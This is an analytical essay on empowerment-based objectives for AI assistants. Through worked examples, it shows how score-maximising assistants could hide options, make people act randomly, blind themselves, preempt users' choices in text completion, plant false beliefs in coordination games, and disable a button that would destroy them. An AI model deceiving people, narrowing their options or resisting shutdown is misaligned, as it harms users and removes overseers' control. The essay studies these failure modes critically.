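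People also get tired and run out of money, which limits how long they can press buttons for no reason. Belikov proposes building similar limits into simulated worlds by making every action use energy. An agent loses control of its movements when its energy is low, which gives it a reason to stop playing and recharge. Without such limits, it may spend all its time flipping a switch with many settings. Belikov thinks nothing in the agent itself is likely to solve this problem, and compares it to people getting hooked on computer games.

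An assistant might not need a suitable machine, because it can supply the outcomes itself. In another of Belikov's examples, one agent sends random messages and a second agent gives a fixed, distinct reply to each. Both score the maximum without achieving anything useful. A chat program could do the same by answering each letter of the alphabet with a different picture. A person who typed letters at random would score log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits per keystroke, more than twice the maximum from the drinks panel.

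### Whether a high score guarantees a high reward

The main reason to think that effective empowerment can't go badly wrong in this way is the theorem by Myers and colleagues for long horizons:

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward

where the average reward is on a scale from 0 to 1.

The proof assumes that every state is reachable in the long run, so one action today has no lasting effect of its own on the distant future. But the person's reward function affects both today's action and everything they do later, so today's action can still carry information about the distant future by revealing what the person wants. The action therefore carries no more information about the distant future than it does about the person's reward function.

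The next step limits how much an action can reveal about the reward function. A Boltzmann chooser with a small β picks almost at random, so their actions reveal little about what they want. Myers and colleagues show that when the k available actions have values between 0 and 1, the entropy of the choice is at least log k − (β/e)². Since entropy can't exceed log k, an action can provide at most (β/e)² of information about the reward function. They then get the theorem by replacing the largest possible value with the value the person actually expects.

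The average reward can't exceed 1, so the theorem also limits the score. For a person with β = 0.1, who chooses almost at random, it allows an effective empowerment of at most about 0.002 bits. On the one-step panel, the same person scores almost 2 bits. These results are consistent because the panel's score depends on the next drink, while the theorem concerns the distant future. The theorem's protection against high scores for random behaviour therefore comes from the long horizon, where the effects of random actions disappear.

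It isn't clear how long the horizon has to be, because the theorem only requires γ to be "sufficiently large". Myers and colleagues used γ = 0.9 in their standard experiments, and found that an assistant that ignored future reward did far worse in the grid with blocks. The version for language models that suggest text uses γ = 0, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Teaching a person to act randomly also violates the assumption that β stays fixed whatever the assistant does. Someone who presses buttons at random in response to a screen no longer acts on what they want to drink. Even if the assistant only lowers β, this raises the score but also changes how the score relates to reward, so a higher score needn't mean a higher reward.

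The other assumptions are also demanding. The theorem averages over reward functions spread evenly across all states of the world, so it gives no guarantee for a person with one particular reward function. It also uses a slightly different score from the rest of the paper, one that conditions on the full history of states and the person's past actions. Myers and colleagues note that this makes no difference if the description of the situation already includes that history. It could matter a great deal for the tea drinker, because someone who has seen them choose tea a hundred times can predict the next press, while someone who sees only today's panel may not be able to.

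The inequality also holds in only one direction. It rules out a high score with a low reward, but the tea drinker has a low score and a high reward. The theorem does not rule out an assistant disturbing that arrangement to raise the score.

#### An error in the geometric explanation

Myers and colleagues also explain effective empowerment geometrically, and the formula they print for this is wrong in general. For each action a, let D(a) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the later states that follow a and the later states that follow the person's behaviour on average. This divergence measures how different two probability distributions are. The mutual information is the average of D(a), weighted by how often the person takes each action:

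I(A; S⁺ | s) = Σ π(a | s) D(a)

The paper's Remark 3.1 instead gives the largest D(a). The average equals the maximum only if every action the person uses has the same divergence and no unused action has a greater one. This is the condition for a policy to achieve the channel capacity.

For the tea drinker, pressing the tea button has a divergence of 0.14 bits and pressing any other button has a divergence of 5.06 bits. The weighted average is 0.58 bits, as before. The formula in the remark would give 5.06 bits, which exceeds the capacity of 2 bits, the maximum for any way of pressing the buttons. For someone who presses at random, every button has a divergence of 2 bits, so the two formulas agree.

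The definition of effective empowerment and the training method both use the average, and the proof of the theorem doesn't rely on the remark. But the geometric picture makes the score look like the size of the set of futures open to a person. This hides the incentive to randomise, because the correct formula also depends on how often the person heads for each future. Taken literally, the formula in the remark would reverse that incentive. Rare actions have the greatest divergence, so an assistant could raise the maximum by making the person more predictable.

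### Counting only the influence that depends on the goal

The person who wants different drinks and the person who presses at random have the same effective empowerment because the score ignores what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues introduce a quantity that distinguishes them. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the person's goal G and the course of events ξ that follows:

goal revelation = I(G; ξ | s) = H(G | s) − H(G | ξ, s)

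Goal revelation is how much an observer's uncertainty about a person's goal falls, on average, when the observer watches what happens. If people behave the same way whatever they want, the observer learns nothing about their goal by watching them, so goal revelation is zero.

On the panel, an observer who thinks the person is equally likely to want any of the four drinks starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. When the purposeful person gets a drink, 0.58 bits remain because it might have been a slip. Goal revelation is therefore 1.42 bits for the purposeful person and zero for the random presser. An assistant that maximised goal revelation would have no reason to make the purposeful person press at random.

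Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show how this quantity fits between individual power and channel capacity:

floor from individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ channel capacity

Directed information is a version of mutual information for situations in which people react to what they see. At each step, it measures how much the person's actions so far improve a prediction of the next state that already uses the earlier states. If the machine serves the wrong drink and the person frowns, the frown and the drink are related, but directed information doesn't count this as influence over the drink. For a single press, it equals mutual information.

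Directed information can't exceed capacity, because capacity is the maximum over all ways of acting and the person's behaviour is one of them. Goal revelation can't exceed directed information, because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions. The gap between them has an exact meaning:

directed information = goal revelation + influence that the goal doesn't explain

This is 2 = 1.42 + 0.58 for the purposeful person and 2 = 0 + 2 for the random presser. An assistant that rewards the total would treat the two as equal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also observe that a person who pursues a known goal without any randomness generates no directed information, since anyone who knows the goal can predict each action. A score of this kind therefore falls as a person becomes more competent at pursuing a settled goal.

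The floor on how much a person's actions reveal about their goal comes from a guessing argument. Suppose an observer always guesses that the person wanted whichever goal they attained. If people usually attain their goals, this guess is usually right, and Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, then limits how uncertain the observer can remain about the goal. The higher a person's individual power, the more their actions must reveal. The argument assumes that all goals are equally likely, that no course of events satisfies two of them, and that the person hasn't attained any at the start. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a floor for overlapping goals, which operators could estimate from logs.

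For the two people at the panel, the chain works out as follows:

| | Purposeful, goals vary evenly | Presses at random |
|---|---|---|
| Floor from individual power (ζ = 2) | 1.07 bits | 0 bits |
| Goal revelation | 1.42 bits | 0 bits |
| Directed information | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Channel capacity | 2 bits | 2 bits |

Goal revelation removes the incentive to randomise, but calculating it requires information that effective empowerment doesn't. Watching someone who always wants tea doesn't show how they would behave if they wanted juice. The assistant has to predict this with a goal-conditioned policy, which models how the person would act under each goal, so it measures what the modelled person would reveal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that their results apply to the real person only as far as the model is accurate.

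Different goals can also lead to identical behaviour. If a hundred goals produce only two observable ways of acting, an observer can learn at most 1 bit about which goal a person has. If someone might order tea for any of fifty reasons, the order doesn't show which reason they had, even if the tea satisfies it. So a person whose actions reveal little about their goals can still have power.

### Influence that serves no goal

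The world with seven switches and four goals shows that the two ends of the chain can be far apart. Capacity is 9 bits with working switches and 3.70 bits with open goals, a difference of 5.30 bits. It is lower with open goals because the person can only go to one of the four goals at one of the three steps, or wait throughout.

Goal revelation gives the opposite ranking. When the goals are open, the person goes straight to theirs and reveals the full 2 bits. If the goals are blocked and the person keeps trying to reach theirs, nothing changes, so events reveal nothing about it. They could signal their goal with the switches instead, but that would reveal at most 2 bits.

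With m switches, N goals and T steps, the capacity is T log₂(m + 1) when the switches work and log₂(NT + 1) when the goals are open. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that working switches give the higher capacity whenever there are at least N + 1 of them. Adding more switches widens the gap without limit, even though nobody has any use for them.

In this example, a person who keeps pursuing their goal has zero directed information with the switchboard, so an assistant that rewarded the influence people actually exercise would prefer to open the goals. But if the assistant could also get the person to play with the switches at random, their directed information over the three steps would rise to 9 bits, while no behaviour can produce more than 3.70 bits with the goals open. An assistant able to change the person's behaviour could therefore choose the same useless switchboard as one that maximised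 capacity.

### Revealing a goal without attaining it

Goal revelation also has a serious weakness, because it doesn't depend on whether people get what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an interface with two possible goals. 90% of the time, it delivers the outcome the person is pursuing, and otherwise it ends in a failure that looks the same for both goals. An observer learns the goal unless the interface fails, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits out of a possible 1.

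If the outcomes are swapped, a person pursuing either goal gets the other. An observer who knows about the swap can still work out what the person wanted 90% of the time, so goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits. But the person never attains their goal, so the floor, which depends on attainment, drops from 0.53 bits to zero. If the interface never failed, goal revelation would be at its 1-bit maximum with or without the swap.

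The same thing would happen on the drinks panel if someone rewired every button to serve the next drink along. A person who wanted tea and didn't know about the change would get it only 3% of the time, when they pressed the wrong button. Goal revelation would still be 1.42 bits, but individual power would fall to about −8.1 bits. This assumes that people keep acting as before. They would probably work out the new wiring after a few drinks, unless the assistant changed it again or kept them from noticing the pattern.

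This case also shows that random behaviour can raise individual power. If someone consistently presses the wrong button, switching to guessing raises their chance of getting tea from 3% to 25%, and their individual power from −8.1 to −2 bits. An assistant might therefore have a reason to make a mistaken person act randomly, but it would gain much more by telling them about the wiring, which would bring them back to 1.73 bits.

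For these reasons, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't recommend goal revelation as an objective. Maximising individual power raises the guaranteed minimum of goal revelation, but maximising goal revelation may not help people attain anything. The researchers also don't claim that individual power is a safe objective on its own.

#### How often the scores agree

In ordinary situations, the scores might agree closely enough that these differences don't matter. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues tested this by generating 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a simulated person chose among eight actions. These led to five possible outcomes with random probabilities, and each outcome was a possible goal.

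The order of the four quantities was the same in all 50,000 states, as the theorem requires. On average, the person had a capacity of 0.585 bits and a goal revelation of 0.497 bits, with a floor of 0.274 bits. Of the initial 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the goal, 1.69 bits remained because outcomes were noisy, and another 0.14 bits because two goals sometimes called for the same action.

Capacity and goal revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of environments, and goal revelation and the floor did in 41.8%. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare this to a coin flip, but that understates the agreement, because a random pick from 50 states would match only 2% of the time. When the picks differed, they were usually close. On average, the state with the highest floor ranked above 96% of states in goal revelation. Agreement over the whole ranking fell as the number of actions and outcomes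 grew.

The simulation's setup favoured agreement between directed information and goal revelation. Every outcome was something a person might want, so there were no useless switches, and nobody had swapped the outcomes. The simulated people also always chose the best action for their goal. Because their behaviour had no randomness, all the influence they exercised revealed their goals, and the two scores were equal in every state. The simulation therefore didn't test how the scores would compare if an assistant could make people act more randomly.

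#### Choosing the list of goals

Individual power penalises random behaviour if the human model is accurate, but it depends on the list of goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that an assistant maximising individual power can exploit the choice of that list. They leave this failure and a proposed fix to a companion manuscript.

On the button panel, listing every drink twice, under two names, doubles the sum in the formula and so adds 1 bit to individual power. Listing each drink under 14 names would give the random presser 1.81 bits, more than the careful tea drinker has with the original list. The floor under goal revelation wouldn't hold for the longer list, because it requires mutually exclusive goals, and one cup of tea satisfies all 14 goals that name tea.

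A designer could prevent this by fixing the list in advance, but writing out everything people might want is hard. Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving the list from a large language model's general knowledge of human goals, which would avoid collecting data about particular people. If the assistant's training could also alter that language model, the assistant might raise its score by changing how the model divides up goals. Heitzig and Potham also offer another version of their framework that doesn't require a separate choice of goals.

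## Raising the score by hiding options the model cannot credit

Individual power falls when the human model predicts mistakes, and the Boltzmann rule predicts more mistakes when a person has more options. An assistant can therefore raise the score by offering fewer options. This may help someone who really would choose badly from a long list. But if the model underestimates how well the person chooses, the assistant removes options they could have used well.

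### The best length for a menu

Suppose the assistant decides how many buttons, k, the drinks panel has. Each button gives a different drink, and each drink is a possible goal. The Boltzmann calculation for four buttons extends to any number, so the person's chance of getting the drink they want is

C = exp(β) / (exp(β) + k − 1)

Every extra button adds 1 to the denominator, because it is one more button they could press by mistake. All k goals have the same chance of success, so individual power is

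I = log₂(k × C^ζ) = log₂ k + ζ log₂ exp(β) − ζ log₂(exp(β) + k − 1)

Adding a drink increases the first term, but it also increases the amount subtracted at the end. The two effects balance where the derivative with respect to k is zero:

1/k = ζ / (exp(β) + k − 1), which gives k = (exp(β) − 1) / (ζ − 1)

Heitzig and Potham state this formula in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and derive it in an appendix. The expression for C printed in the appendix already includes the exponent ζ, so readers checking it should not apply ζ again. With ζ = 2, the best menu has about 19 options for a person with β = 3 and two for a person with β = 1.

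Heitzig and Potham count this as an advantage over channel capacity. The capacity of a panel with k working buttons is log₂ k, which rises with every button added, so an assistant that maximised capacity would add as many as it could. A panel with 1,000 buttons has a capacity of almost 10 bits, but a person with β = 3 would get the drink they wanted from it only 2% of the time, and their individual power would be −1.36 bits. An assistant that maximised individual power would stop adding buttons long before it reached 1,000.

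But the assistant would leave the person with more options than they can use reliably. With ζ = 2, the chance of success at the highest-scoring menu length is only slightly above one half. The tea drinker, whose β is 3.41, gets tea 91% of the time from four buttons and has an individual power of 1.73 bits. The highest-scoring panel for them has 29 buttons, which raises their individual power to 2.97 bits but cuts their chance of getting tea to 52%.

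The best menu length depends on the reliability parameter ζ as much as on β. For a person with β = 1, the best menu has two options at ζ = 2 but about 17 at ζ = 1.1. At ζ = 1 there is no best length, because every added option raises the score. So the Boltzmann chooser's mistakes don't justify a shorter menu by themselves. If the person is equally likely to want any of the drinks, removing a button makes the remaining drinks easier to get and the removed one impossible, but it never increases their overall chance of getting the one they want. Removing a button can raise the score only because of the extra weight on reliability.

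### When the model underestimates the person

Suppose the person's β is 3, but the human model sets it to 1. Given two buttons, the person presses the right one 95% of the time, while the model predicts 73%. The panel currently has 19 buttons, which is the best number for this person.

At β = 1, the model predicts that the person will get the drink they want only 13.1% of the time. The sum in the formula is 19 × 0.131² = 0.33, so the estimate is −1.61 bits. If the assistant removes 17 buttons, the predicted chance rises to 73.1%, the sum to 2 × 0.731² = 1.07, and the estimate to 0.10 bits, a gain of 1.71 bits.

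At the true β of 3, the person had a 52.7% chance of getting whichever of the 19 drinks they wanted, which gives log₂(19 × 0.527²) = 2.40 bits. With two buttons they have 0.86 bits, so their power has fallen by 1.54 bits even though the estimate went up.

The assistant could also keep two drinks on the front of the panel and add a third button, "more drinks", that opens a second page with the other 17. In the table, the person values that button according to their chance of finding the drink they want on the next page, with no discount for the extra step. The last column assumes they are equally likely to want any of the 19 drinks.

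| Menu | Estimate (β = 1) | Person's power (β = 3) | Person gets the drink they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 drinks | −1.61 bits | 2.40 bits | 53% |
| Two drinks and a "more drinks" button | −0.49 bits | 2.15 bits | 46% |
| Two drinks only | 0.10 bits | 0.86 bits | 10% |

Across the three menus, the more power the person has, the lower the estimate. Offering the second page would preserve most of the person's power but lower the assistant's score by 0.59 bits. Counting the starting state as an extra goal changes these numbers but not their order.

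Someone who wants one of the two remaining drinks is better off, because their chance of getting it rises from 53% to 95%, but everyone else gets nothing they want. The formula also gives the assistant no reason to keep the popular drinks, because it weights all the listed goals equally.

This cut would lower the other two scores. Channel capacity would fall from 4.25 bits to 1 bit. For a person with one settled goal that is still on the menu, effective empowerment would fall from 2.97 to 0.28 bits, because they would make fewer slips.

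The damage depends on the size of the error in β. Each extra unit of β makes the best menu roughly 2.7 times as long, or a little more. If the model set β to 2, the assistant would offer six drinks and the person would have 1.94 bits of power, a loss of less than half a bit. Overestimating β also reduces the person's power. If the person's β were 1 and the model set it to 3, the assistant would expand a two-drink menu to 19, and the person's power would fall from 0.10 to −1.61 bits.

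An assistant may also have better ways to reduce mistakes. Heitzig and Potham allow β to depend on the situation, which gives the assistant a reason to seek situations in which people choose more reliably. Clear labels or a search box might help people do so. If the model predicted that a better layout would raise β from 1 to 3, the estimate with all 19 drinks would be 2.40 bits, far more than with the short menu. In another of their examples, a person errs 10% of the time when giving an order, and the discount is 0.99 per step. If the assistant asks them to confirm once before it acts, their discounted chance of success rises from 0.89 to 0.96.

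These alternatives still depend on the model. If it estimates a separate β for every layout, some estimates will be too high, and the assistant will favour those layouts. Heitzig and Potham (2025) name β among the parameters most exposed to "wishful thinking".

The same kind of misjudgement can affect tools and controls. Heitzig and Potham expect an assistant to provide something dangerous only if it predicts that the person will most probably not harm themselves with it. An assistant that underestimated a carpenter's skill might therefore withhold a power saw. They also analyse an assistant with one button that pauses it and another that destroys it. Destruction would permanently end its help, so the assistant usually disables the destroy button unless it thinks the person is very unlikely to press it. The model uses a fixed probability that the person will press the button and doesn't represent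 whether they would have a good reason.

### How a short menu can hide the error

If the assistant kept checking its predictions, it might discover that the person is more reliable than it thought, but a short menu slows this down. Suppose the assistant learns after each choice whether the person got the drink they wanted, and compares β = 1 with β = 3. With 19 buttons, the two values give predicted success rates of 13% and 53%, and it takes about seven choices on average to favour the true value by 20 to 1. With two buttons, the predicted rates are 73% and 95%, and reaching the same confidence takes about 18 choices.

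That calculation assumes the person wants one of the drinks still on the panel. Suppose they always want juice, which the assistant has removed. Neither remaining button gives them juice, so under the Boltzmann rule they press each half the time. If the assistant assumes they want one of the two remaining drinks, they look like someone with β = 0. For such a person, individual power with ζ = 2 is −log₂ k, which is highest when k = 1. The assistant would then remove another button, even though its removal of juice caused the behaviour that seems to justify this.

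An assistant could avoid this mistake by allowing for goals that the menu doesn't serve, or by asking what the person had hoped to find. But it may not update β at all. In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 learning method, the assistant first predicts how people would behave, then keeps those predictions fixed while it learns its own policy. Heitzig and Potham mention that an assistant might estimate β from observations, but their method doesn't require it.

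Heitzig and Potham also make the assistant's choices partly random, in part so that it can explore and improve its model of the world. The assistant would therefore sometimes show the full menu, but perhaps not often. With the settings from their small simulation, and counting only the person's power at the moment of choosing, it would pick the two-drink menu about 670 times as often as the full one.

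### Whether fewer options help people

A defender of short menus could reply that showing too few options does little harm, because people often do worse with more. Psychologists use the term choice overload for cases where a larger selection leaves people less willing to choose, or less satisfied with what they chose. If the effect were large and general, the assistant's low estimate of β might be roughly right in practice.

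The evidence doesn't support a general rule about whether more options help or hurt. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 conditions from 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect of offering more options was close to zero, but some experiments found strong choice overload, while in others a larger selection made choosing easier or people more satisfied.

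A later meta-analysis, *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (2015), covers 99 observations and 7,202 participants. It identifies four factors that help determine when a large selection does harm, including how complex the set of options is. On this view, an average effect near zero can result from overload in some settings and benefits in others. Zhang and Xu note that many researchers still consider the findings inconsistent, even after several meta-analyses, and they look for a mechanism that could explain the pattern.

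Field data are also mixed. *Choice Frictions in Large Assortments* follows customers of an online food delivery platform as its selection grew. A larger selection brought in more new customers, which suggests that many people value the extra options, but it also reduced how often customers bought. That drop fits the idea that long lists are tiring to search, but it doesn't show that people were less able to get the meal they wanted.

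None of this research directly tests the formula for the best menu. Heitzig and Potham's result concerns how often people pick something other than what they want, whereas much of this research measures satisfaction, motivation and purchases. Satisfaction is an imperfect measure of such mistakes, because a person can choose what they wanted and still wonder about the alternatives, or make a mistake and never notice.

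The Boltzmann rule is doubtful for long lists. If the tea drinker had 500 contacts in their phone and the same β of 3.41, the rule would predict that they call the right person about 6% of the time. People do far better than that because the list is alphabetical and they can search it. A designer could fit a separate β to each kind of list, but a value measured on one interface is little help in estimating the value for another.

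So the research gives an assistant some reason to simplify a complex choice for a person who is struggling with it. It gives much less support to a rule that counts a third drink as harmful, as the formula does at β = 1, where adding it lowers the score from 0.10 to −0.01 bits. It also gives no reason to prefer hiding options to putting them on a second page, where a person who wants juice can still find it.

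### Restricting what the assistant observes

Effective empowerment doesn't reward the short menu, but it may reward an assistant for hiding information from itself. Myers and colleagues raise this risk in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* but don't work through an example.

In the example with shuffled drink labels, leaving the labels out of the description raised the score from 0.58 to 2 bits because the assistant could no longer predict the presses. An assistant that controls its own observations could therefore raise the score by missing clues about what the person is about to do, as long as it still sees what the person did and the result.

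Suppose a person cooks one of four dishes each evening, following a plan on the fridge door that changes daily without any pattern. A kitchen robot that reads the plan can predict the dish perfectly. It then learns nothing new about dinner from the person's choice, so the person's effective empowerment is zero. If the robot parks where it can't see the fridge, all four dishes look equally likely to the robot until the person starts cooking, and the score rises to 2 bits.

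The person can cook the same dishes as before, but the robot is less useful because it can no longer tell which ingredients to fetch. If the robot looked away from everything, it couldn't tell the finished dishes apart either, so the person's choice would appear to have no effect and the score would be zero again.

This problem is more serious when the assistant controls what it observes. In the experiments by Myers and colleagues, the person and the assistant have no separate observations, so the assistant has none of its own to restrict. A robot that aims its own camera, or a program that decides which documents to open, would have more opportunity to restrict what it observes. Myers and colleagues still expect the objective to lead to good behaviour in many cases where the person and the assistant don't share a description.

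### Writing the predictable parts for someone

An assistant that completes text can also remove a choice by making it before the person does. The text-suggesting assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* is trained with an algorithm called Empower to learn where to stop writing. The aim is to get the person quickly to a point where their next decision matters more.

The algorithm prepares its training examples from existing text. It takes a document and cuts it at a random point, so that the assistant will see only the part before the cut. A pre-trained language model then assigns a probability to what the writer actually wrote next. The algorithm keeps the longest continuation that satisfies

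−log(probability of the continuation, given the text so far) < η

The threshold η controls how predictable the continuation has to be. With base-2 logarithms, the continuation's total probability must be above 2^−η. Each added word can only lower that probability, so the continuation ends just before the word that would break this limit. The assistant then learns to produce that continuation when it sees the text before the cut.

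For example, a teacher is writing a program to calculate final grades. The cut comes after the first line, and the second line is what the teacher wrote next:

```python
def final_grade(scores):
    return sum(scores) / len(scores)
```

Suppose the language model gives these probabilities, which are invented for illustration:

| Next piece of text | Probability | Running total of −log₂ |
|---|---|---|
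| `return sum(scores)` | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| `/ len(scores)` | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| The start of a function for letter grades | 0.30 | 1.96 |

With η = 0.32, the value used in the simulated experiments, the continuation needs a total probability above about 80%, so it ends after `len(scores)` and the assistant learns to write the whole line. With η = 4, the value used in the user study, a total probability of just over 6% is enough, so the continuation would also include the start of the next function.

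The completed line determines how the teacher will grade, even though it looks like routine code. The teacher could have used the median or dropped each student's lowest score. The plain average is more common, so the language model can predict it more easily, and the algorithm measures only predictability. In the terms used for the journey home, the option of dropping the lowest score exists, and the teacher may have noticed it, but the algorithm gives almost no credit for leaving the choice open.

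The way Empower estimates entropy makes this more likely. Entropy averages the improbability of everything the writer might do next, but Empower uses only the improbability of what the writer actually did, which the paper calls a rough approximation. Suppose that nine teachers in ten use the average and one drops the lowest score, and that the language model assigns these choices the same probabilities. The entropy is 0.47 bits, so a rule that used it with η = 0.32 would always stop and leave the decision to the teacher. The single-sample estimate is 0.15 bits for each teacher who used the average and 3.32 for the one who didn't, so the assistant learns to write the average in nine cases and to stop in only one.

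The language model is also given only the text so far, not the problem the program is meant to solve. If the school's rules require teachers to drop the lowest score, the plain average may still be predictable to the model. A sample completion in the paper's prompt shows how a suggestion can add a decision. The writer has typed `def whoami(name:`, and the completion adds a second parameter, `age`, that nothing in the text required. The sample only shows the assistant what format to use, so it isn't evidence of what the trained assistant writes.

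The teacher can reject the suggestion or edit it later, unlike the person whose panel has lost 17 drinks. If the teacher had already decided to drop the lowest score, they will probably notice that the suggestion differs. The risk is greater if they hadn't yet considered dropping it, because a finished line gives them little reason to think about it. Most of what Empower completes is probably less consequential than a grading rule, and most participants in the user study preferred Empower to the alternative.

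Empower also gives the assistant no reward for making people more predictable, because the algorithm uses a fixed language model to select all the training text before the assistant learns to imitate it. But if developers later trained a new version on programs people wrote with the assistant's help, those programs would contain more plain averages. The new language model would predict the plain average even more easily, and the next assistant would leave the choice to the teacher less often.

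## Raising the score by changing what people believe

An assistant can change what a person does without removing any of their options, by changing what they think those options lead to. People act on their beliefs, but the results of their actions depend on the facts. Individual power depends on both the beliefs and the facts, so an assistant that maximises it has a reason to correct some false beliefs and to create new ones.

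### The chance a person expects and the chance the assistant credits

In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham give the assistant a model of the person. For each possible goal, the assistant first works out how much each action seems worth to the person. This depends on how the person expects other people to act, which is based partly on social norms. These expectations needn't be correct, and the model treats them as fixed in any given state. The person is also cautious about the assistant, and assumes that it will choose the response that is worst for their goal among those it hasn't ruled out.

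The person then acts partly from habit and partly by the Boltzmann rule:

policy = ν × habit + (1 − ν) × Boltzmann choice

where ν (nu) is the probability of acting from habit. From this policy, the assistant calculates two values for each goal:

Vᵐ = the chance of success if others and the assistant behave as the person assumes

Vᵉ = the chance of success if they behave as the assistant predicts

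Both are discounted for delay. Vᵐ guides the person's choices, but only Vᵉ counts towards individual power.

An example in the paper's supplement is similar. A robot has two unlabelled buttons and plans to bring tea if the person presses the left one and coffee if they press the right one. Because the robot hasn't promised this, the cautious person expects nothing from either button and presses one at random. Vᵐ is zero, but Vᵉ is 0.5 because the robot knows its own plan. If the robot labels the buttons and commits to following the labels, a person with β = 3 and ν = 0.2, whose habit is to press either button equally often, presses the button for the drink they want 86% of the time. Both values are then 0.86. Heitzig and Potham include the caution to give the assistant a reason to make such commitments, not because they think people are really that suspicious.

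A belief that only makes the person more hopeful raises Vᵐ and adds nothing to the score. To raise Vᵉ, a belief has to change what someone does. A false belief can't improve the choices of a single person who is fully rational and has no habits, because that person already makes the best use of the truth. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) discusses two kinds of exception. First, when people have competing interests, common knowledge can leave all of them worse off. Second, a person who follows the Boltzmann rule may make more mistakes with complete information, so even an assistant that shares their goals exactly may have a reason to withhold some of it.

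In the 2026 version of the framework, Heitzig and Potham calculate a single capability for each goal instead of two separate values. They accept any goal-conditioned policy as the human model and keep the mixture of habit and Boltzmann choice only as an example. A theorem about commitments replaces the worst-case assumption with a milder one, that people give some probability to every action the assistant hasn't ruled out. But the human policy still responds to a situation shaped by the assistant's past actions. That situation can include beliefs the assistant has led people to hold, so a false belief can still raise the score.

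### When two people both gain from a false belief

The supplement to the 2025 paper illustrates Heitzig and Potham's prediction about false beliefs with a game in which two fully rational people each have one goal. Their chances of attaining it depend on whether they cooperate or defect:

| First person | Second person | First person's chance | Second person's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3/4 | 3/4 |
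| Cooperates | Defects | 1/3 | 1 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 1 | 1/3 |
| Defects | Defects | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Each person does best by cooperating if the other defects and defecting if the other cooperates. If both correctly predict the other's action, one cooperates and the other defects. But if the assistant convinces each of them that the other will defect, both cooperate. Each then expects a one-third chance of success but actually has a three-quarters chance.

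The assistant's reward is much higher when it deceives both people. With the paper's parameters, the reward depends on a penalty of 1/(Vᵉ)² for each person, which is large for anyone with little power. The penalties add up to 1 + 9 = 10 when beliefs are correct and about 3.6 when both people are deceived.

Heitzig and Potham say that the larger total might justify the manipulation. The conclusions of both papers leave open whether the manipulation is undesirable, though they also suggest a penalty for inaccurate beliefs. The 2026 paper presents the prediction as a hypothesis and does not analyze it formally.

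An honest assistant could do almost as well in this game by privately recommending an action to each person. Suppose both people know there is a 25% chance that it tells both to cooperate, and a 75% chance that it tells one of them, chosen at random, to defect and the other to cooperate. Someone told to defect knows that the other person was told to cooperate, so defecting is best. Someone told to cooperate has a 50% chance of success whether they cooperate or defect, so they lose nothing by following the advice. Each person then succeeds 69% of the time, compared with 75% under the deception, and nobody believes anything false. But the reward could still be higher under the deception, because 75% of the time the honest method leaves one person with only a one-third chance of success.

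### A stag hunt

The stag hunt, another standard game, shows how a false belief can help someone who doesn't always choose well. Two people each choose to hunt either a stag, which they can catch only if both take part, or a hare, which either can catch alone. The list of goals contains "stag" and "hare", and the assistant treats them as equally likely when it predicts what the other person will do. Let β = 3 and ζ = 2, with one step, no habits and no credit for the starting state.

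Someone who wants a hare hunts one 95.3% of the time and always catches it when they do. For someone who wants a stag, hunting a hare is worth 0 and hunting a stag is worth p, the probability they assign to the other person joining in. They hunt the stag with probability exp(3p) / (exp(3p) + 1).

If both people's beliefs are accurate, p must equal the rate at which people really hunt stags, averaged over the two goals:

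p = ½ × exp(3p) / (exp(3p) + 1) + ½ × 0.047

The only solution is p ≈ 0.41. At that value, someone who wants a stag hunts one 77% of the time and gets one 32% of the time. Individual power is log₂(0.953² + 0.318²), or about 0.01 bits.

Now suppose the assistant tells both people that the other will certainly hunt the stag. Anyone who wants a stag hunts it 95.3% of the time. The other person joins in only half the time, because half the time they want a hare, so the chance of success is 47.6%. Individual power rises to log₂(0.953² + 0.476²), or about 0.18 bits. A person who wants a stag expects to succeed 95% of the time, but the assistant knows the true figure is 48%.

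The whole gain comes from the Boltzmann rule. A fully rational person who wanted only a stag would hunt it however poor the odds, because a hare is no use to them, so individual power would be 0.32 bits with or without the lie. Under the Boltzmann rule, poor odds make people give up on the stag 23% of the time. That may be realistic, since people do get discouraged. But if it isn't, the assistant deceives people without increasing their power.

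The assistant can't honestly announce better odds. If it told both people that the chance was 60%, they would hunt the stag more often, but only 45% of the time. The only announcement that would come true is 41%. A prediction that affects what it predicts is called performative, and Heitzig and Potham point out that an assistant can't always avoid making such predictions. If the two people instead told each other which animal they wanted, individual power would rise to 0.16 bits, almost as high as with the lie.

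The case for the lie also depends on the list of goals. Adding one more goal changes the result:

| Possible goals | Accurate beliefs | Both believe the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Stag, hare | 0.01 bits | 0.18 bits |
| Stag, hare, anything to eat | 0.85 bits | 0.76 bits |
| Stag, hare, coming home with nothing | 0.32 bits | 0.26 bits |

Someone who just wants to eat usually hunts a hare if they know the odds, and gets a meal 93% of the time. If they believe the lie, the two hunts look equally good to them, and they get a meal only 75% of the time. Heitzig and Potham normally require every outcome to satisfy some goal, but they drop this requirement in their game of cooperation and defection. This example drops it too, because few people want to come home with nothing.

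Some beliefs become true because people hold them. In another example from the 2025 supplement, a person can repeat a rewarding action indefinitely, but one wrong choice permanently ends the rewards. The action is worth more to someone who expects to keep choosing it, so confidence makes them more likely to choose it. With β = 0.275 and a discount of 0.99, the equations have three solutions, in which the person makes the right choice about 73%, 85% or almost 100% of the time. The supplement lists 52%, 59% and 72%, but these don't satisfy the equations as stated. An assistant that encouraged someone enough to move them from the lowest solution to the highest would raise their power and leave them with a true belief.

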